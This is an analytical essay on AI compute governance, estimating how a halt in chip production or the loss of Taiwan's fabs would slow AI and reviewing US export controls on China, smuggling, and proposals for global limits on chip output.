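The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing at that rate, the world's installed computing power will eventually grow at the same rate, because recent chips make up most of it. If the world then had 100 units of computing power, it would have 250 a year later. If every chipmaker stopped production for that year, it would still have 100, or 40% of what it would otherwise have had.

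This estimate assumes that no chips wear out. Epoch AI puts their typical life at three to six years. Because sales have grown so fast, few chips are old, and owners would retire between 1% and 10% of the total during the halt. At worst, that would lower the result to 36% of trend. The growth rate matters more, because installed compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and at that rate a halt would leave compute at 33% of trend.

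If chip factories stopped, data centers could keep adding machines for a while. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, but if installation takes three months, only 16 million were running. The capacity to run AI agents would fall further below its trend than raw computing power would. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. Much of the difference came from newer chips, so a one-year halt could leave agent capacity at about 22% of its trend level.

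What happens afterward depends on the condition of the fabs.

| | Trend | Output resumes where it stopped | Output resumes at the trend level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the halt | 250 | 100 (40%) | 100 (40%) |
| One year later | 625 | 250 (40%) | 475 (76%) |
| Two years later | 1,563 | 625 (40%) | 1,413 (90%) |

If a government closes the fabs but companies keep designing chips and building plants, the result could resemble the last column. Only the chips that would have been made that year are lost, and they soon matter little. If the halt also stops construction, the world stays a year behind, and destroying the fabs would be worse. Catching up would be expensive in any case. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the supply of compute responds slowly, with an adjustment time of about two years. But AI companies have far more reason to pay for a recovery than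 hard-drive makers had in 2012.

### Losing Taiwan alone

Taiwan makes 92% of leading-edge processors and other logic chips, and TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints. If 92% of new AI computing power depends on Taiwan and other producers keep growing on trend, a year without Taiwan's output would add 12 units to the original 100 instead of 150. The total of 112 units would be 45% of trend, only slightly above the 40% left by a worldwide halt.

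A three-month blockade at the start of the year, followed by output at the trend level, would leave about 90%. A two-year war would leave 23%. If plants elsewhere could supply 20% of AI chips, the one-year figure would rise to 52%, but those plants also use Taiwanese materials and packaging.

The loss could easily last longer than two years. In 2022, Eric Breckenfeld, who directed technology policy at the US Semiconductor Industry Association, said that without Taiwan's engineers the industry would be at least a decade behind. TSMC's Arizona fabs have since reduced that risk somewhat, although much of the company's expertise is still in Taiwan.

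Sources disagree about who would suffer most. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, an invasion would damage AI in the West much more than in China, because the West would lose its source of new AI chips. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. Existing chips would also favor the United States, which has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, against about 10% for China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A halt would preserve that lead for as long as the chips kept working.

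### Why AI would slow by less than its hardware

Researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Stewart reports that AI prices are falling faster than those of any earlier transformative technology. These figures overstate what algorithms alone would achieve during a halt, because they include savings from cheaper hardware. It is also easier to match last year's performance at a lower cost than to surpass it.

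Leading companies could also take over chips from other users. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest ran things like recommendation systems and smaller companies' models. Anthropic has already agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data center, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2.

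A rough calculation combines the two effects. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year. Suppose better algorithms also triple what each chip can achieve every year, so that a leading company's effective compute normally grows 12-fold. During a halt, the company might still double its chips in a year by taking chips from other users, and with the same algorithmic gains its effective compute would grow sixfold. If each doubling of effective compute counts as equal progress, the company progresses at 72% of its usual pace (ln 6 / ln 12) and loses a little over three months for each year of the halt. If algorithms improve only twofold a year, the pace is 67%.

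The second year would be harder, because a company can take over the same chips only once. Progress would fall to 44% of its usual pace with threefold algorithmic gains and to 33% with twofold gains. Those figures may be too high, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms and would compete with paying customers for them during a shortage.

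## Whether governments can control chip production

Chip factories may be easy for a state to shut down, but governments still have to want to act and agree on how. Gwern cited the control of nuclear weapons as a precedent for such an agreement.

### The nuclear comparison

Gwern counted only eight nuclear powers 67 years after Hiroshima (the usual count is nine), although people at the start of the nuclear age generally expected the bomb to spread from country to country. Several countries had given up their weapons or programs, and the newer nuclear powers had built fairly crude bombs. Weapons designers learn much of what they know by practice and can't fully write it down, so a latecomer can repeat an old success more easily than match the current leaders. Gwern concluded that a cutting-edge technology is much easier to suppress than a decades-old one.

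Keeping up with Moore's law is even harder, because the most advanced chips keep improving. Gwern imagines North Korea having to double the power of its bombs every 18 months. If it started at 50 kilotons, after ten doublings, or 15 years, it would have to match the Soviet Tsar Bomba, the largest bomb ever exploded, and 18 months later it would need a bomb twice as powerful.

The LessWrong commenter "see" called the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation a "very, very bad analogy". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty put no controls on the five countries that already made nuclear weapons. Those five dominated the world militarily and gained by keeping others out. Several of the countries best placed to build a bomb already had something close to one through NATO's sharing arrangements. But a limit on chips would hurt every country that signed it, even those that only buy computers. The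 commenter also expected buyers to smuggle in better chips from wherever they remained legal.

Gwern replied by asking how many decades China would need to catch up without foreign suppliers. This is a good argument that the leading countries could hold back a follower, but "see" had doubted that they would hold back themselves. Both look right so far. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips, which favors the countries already ahead, much as the nuclear treaty did. No major producer has agreed to limit its own output.

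The comparison to nuclear weapons works better for chip factories than for chips. Countries keep the bombs they build, but chipmakers sell millions of chips, and a smuggler can move a server full of them in a crate.

### Would a state attack a fab?

Gwern also concluded from the nuclear record that governments would not use force. In the late 1940s, the United States was the only nuclear power and expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb within five to ten years. Some people proposed a first strike, an ultimatum or a world government with sole control of nuclear weapons. The US government did none of these things and accepted an arms race. Gwern thought the case for acting then was clearer in every way than the case for stopping AGI. He therefore predicted with "~100% confidence" that no state would ever make a conventional military attack on fabs to delay AGI.

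Nobody has proved Gwern wrong, but he relied heavily on a case in which the target was a great power. States do attack the nuclear programs of weaker rivals. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Feith's Senate testimony in favor of stricter export controls, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), describes Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear leaders in 2025.

*Superintelligence Strategy* expects something similar in AI, arguing that states would sabotage a rival's project if they feared it would give the rival a decisive advantage. They would probably target data centers, aiming to stop one competitor, so such an attack would not contradict Gwern's forecast as he worded it. But a state willing to strike a data center would have some reason to consider striking the fab that makes its chips. The best protection for today's leading fabs is that most are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United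 States, where an attack could start a much larger war. Gwern's forecast will probably hold, though "~100%" is too confident.

### How American rules reach a Taiwanese fab

US export controls are the closest real test of Gwern's idea. The US government has leverage over TSMC's fabs through their suppliers. Fabs around the world use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, and many chip designers use American software. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law covers certain goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC may therefore need an American license to send a chip from Taiwan to China. If it ignored the rule, it would risk losing access to machines, parts and software that it can't easily replace.

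Gwern noted that all the leading fabs were within fighter range of American bases, but the fabs' dependence on American suppliers has turned out to be more useful for controlling chip production.

The controls cover both chips and the machines that make them, because China could get around a ban on either one alone. Feith explains that finished chips give China computing power now, and the machines would let it make advanced chips later. Banning only chips would encourage China to import more machines, while Chinese companies could still buy chips from Nvidia if only the machines were banned.

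### From October 2022 to December 2026

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest rule, describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US begins restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them |
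| October 2023 | It extends the chip rules to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces a worldwide licensing system and stricter checks on foundries' customers |
| April–July 2025 | The Trump administration blocks Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, then allows it again; in between, it stops enforcing the worldwide system |
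| December 2025 | It agrees to sales of the more powerful H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government |
| January 2026 | It starts reviewing H200 licenses case by case |
| November 2026 | It restricts remote access and adds license requirements for five more countries |

The January 2026 conditions included volume caps, customer screening and independent testing in the United States, according to a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants tighter controls. Sellers also had to certify that there was enough supply and foundry capacity.

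In July, a US official told Congress that China had received only a "very small quantity" of the chips, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. This was partly because Beijing required its own import licenses, and ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries only in August. James (2026) adds in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China.

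Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-center chips in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On November 17 it announced that it had stopped shipping them. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

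Two days later, the remote-access rule took effect. Previously, a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import. Now a seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Existing data centers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license. The five countries now subject to license requirements are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there.

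Congress may go further. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects it to pass three measures by the end of the year. One would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Another would stop ASML from selling China its older immersion lithography machines, which current rules only partly restrict.

### Taxes on chips

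Gwern mentioned financial penalties only in passing. The closest example so far is the 25% charge on H200 sales, which would bring in $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales. Trump called it a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), although a tariff normally falls on imports. If Nvidia raised its price enough to keep its income per chip unchanged, the buyer would pay a third more (1 / 0.75 = 1.33).

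Even a worldwide tax of this size would barely slow AI. If buyers kept their budgets the same and a quarter of the money went to governments, buyers would get 25% less computing power. The computing power of the chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year, so that growth would make up the difference in under four months (ln(1/0.75) / ln 2.5 = 0.31 years). The tax would also give governments a reason to want more chip sales, since they would collect a share of the revenue.

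An ordinary import tariff would mostly affect where chips come from. It makes foreign chips more expensive than domestic ones, which rewards companies for building fabs at home. This effectively subsidizes domestic fabs, whereas Gwern's regulator would withdraw subsidies.

### What the controls have done to China

China makes few advanced AI chips. Feith cites estimates of 2026 output from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, and the United States 6.89 million (a figure that must include American designs made in Taiwan). He also says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei is about four years behind whether one accepts Feith's view that its newest chip still lags Nvidia's H100 of 2022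 or the House committee's view that an earlier Huawei chip is comparable to the H100.

Some of Huawei's output used chiplets made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Chiplets are small dies that designers combine into a larger processor. TSMC made nearly three million of them for a Chinese company called Sophgo, which presented them as its own product but diverted them to Huawei.

The controls on machines have worked best where they were strictest. The Netherlands has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, and China still can't make 5-nanometer chips at scale. Governments restricted sales of the older deep ultraviolet machines to some Chinese fabs but not others, and Chinese companies bought as many as they could. China's share of ASML's deep ultraviolet sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Chinese fabs have since upgraded older machines with second-hand components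 to keep making 7-nanometer chips.

Smuggling has also been as tempting as predicted. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Nvidia's licensed sales in a whole quarter came to $2.4 billion, which buys about 80,000 H200s at an assumed $30,000 each and may have been an eighth of what smugglers had already supplied. More precise figures may be slow to arrive. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December that he believed smuggling was happening. But McGuire complains that Huang gave no useful answer about how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting them.

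Other Chinese companies used chips abroad. The House committee cites reports that Alibaba trained its Qwen models in Southeast Asia and that ByteDance was using about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia. The November rule may stop deployments of that size, but it is too recent to judge.

China's best models are only some months behind the American ones, even though the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. The lag may be this short because effective compute grows so quickly. If better algorithms and more hardware together multiply a leading company's effective compute by 12 each year, as assumed earlier for a normal year, a sevenfold disadvantage amounts to a lag of about nine or ten months (ln 7.2 / ln 12 = 0.79 years). This estimate is rough because it treats each country as one company. Chinese developers have also narrowed the gap by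 designing efficient models and, according to the committee, by training on the outputs of American ones.

### Gwern's China question

Gwern worried that government control of chip production would eventually stop working. He quoted the designer of China's Loongson processor, who in about 2011 expected China to match Intel and its peers in 20 years. Gwern thought that by 2041 the important chip factories might all be in mainland China, where the United States could not regulate them or safely attack them.

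China now looks unlikely to reach parity by 2031. Huawei is about four years behind Nvidia, and the gap is growing if Feith's forecast is right. The House committee also finds that China makes almost none of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. China could still close the gap in the 2030s, particularly if it learned to build its own lithography machines.

Two opposing accounts describe how the controls affect Chinese self-sufficiency. One is that they speed it up by giving Huawei customers who have nowhere else to buy chips, which Beijing could not easily have arranged alone. Those customers' money pays for research, and Chinese fabs gain a reason to try local machines that they would once have rejected. James writes that by the time the H200s reached China, it was too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had cornered the market.

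Feith replies that China wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls. It came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without facing comparable restrictions, and he thinks lifting the chip controls would only subsidize the same effort. This is persuasive about China's intentions, but it doesn't show how much faster Chinese companies now move because of the controls. Huawei's share of its home market is poor evidence for either side, since its strongest competitor can hardly sell there. Output figures support Feith for now, but the argument that controls speed up self-sufficiency is mostly about the next decade, so it could still turn out to be right.

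Gwern also doubted that China would ever join an agreement to slow chip progress. He argued that its government depends on economic growth, regards international agreements as tools of a system stacked against it, and feels entitled to do whatever the West did while developing. He also thought its chip companies would be rich enough to resist. He expected some of this to change before 2040. US chip controls have probably strengthened his point about international agreements. In July 2026, Beijing denounced three proposed American measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

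Yet China has limited its own supply of computing power by restricting H200 imports. Feith suggests that some officials want to force Chinese developers to rely on Huawei. If so, Beijing will accept slower AI for a while in return for independence, but this doesn't show that it would do the same for safety.

### A lead over a rival is not a limit

Export controls show that governments can direct the output of a few fabs. The United States uses them to try to keep an edge over China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), whereas the regulator Gwern imagined wanted everyone to have slower chips.

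American governments have meanwhile subsidized more fabs. New York State reportedly contributed $1 billion to a GlobalFoundries plant around 2012. The CHIPS Act, which subsidizes chip factories across the country, became law two months before the October 2022 controls. In its announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security also promises to promote American technology around the world.

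The controls may not have reduced the world's supply of AI chips. One of the House committee's complaints about H200 exports is that they use up scarce memory and packaging that American data centers need. By the same reasoning, as long as TSMC can sell everything it makes, a chip that China can't buy goes to someone else. The controls then shift computing power from China to other countries, and the total stays about the same.

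A country nine months ahead could still, in principle, pause for nine months without falling behind. But its government would have to choose to use its lead that way, and Feith wants the United States to preserve its lead.

### Proposals that would limit everyone

A few recent proposals are closer to Gwern's idea. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would have governments register and inspect chip factories. These factories suit inspection because, as Gwern noted, they are few, large and hard to hide. Inspectors could count lithography machines and finished wafers, then compare the totals with the chips that arrive in data centers. This would also help against smuggling, since governments would have a record of how many chips were made.

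In the plan's LessWrong discussion, a commenter suggested dismantling the chip supply chain instead. That would be hard to reverse, because engineers would scatter and take their tacit knowledge with them. It would also end the supply of new processors for phones, cars and hospitals, while existing AI chips kept running for years. The harm seems far out of proportion because AI chips are such a small share of production.

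A proposal in Tech Policy Press would place limits on the chips themselves. Export controls have already shown that such limits can be avoided. Nvidia has sold China chips that fall just under the American limits, and the House committee warns that designers can avoid the stricter foundry checks by staying below 30 billion transistors. Buyers can also connect many weak chips to do the work of a few strong ones, though this takes more power and equipment. Governments would therefore need to limit the number of chips as well as how powerful each one is.

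Critics of any such system worry about surveillance, since a government that can locate every AI chip may learn a great deal about the people using them. The risk depends on what inspectors monitor. They can count wafers at a few dozen plants without learning what anybody does with a computer. Checking what a data center is training is more intrusive, and tracking individual chips after their sale could be abused. Limiting production requires much less surveillance than trying to approve every use.

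China's participation is a harder problem, although the export controls have given other countries some time. If everyone else stopped making AI chips and Huawei's output grew 2.5-fold a year from its 2026 level, Huawei would take four to five years to reach the annual output of the United States in 2026. Continued controls on chipmaking machines could lengthen that period, and successful Chinese lithography could shorten it. A general limit could therefore begin without China and survive for a few years, but the countries that signed it would give up their own growth while China's continued, a bargain that "see" thought nobody would accept.
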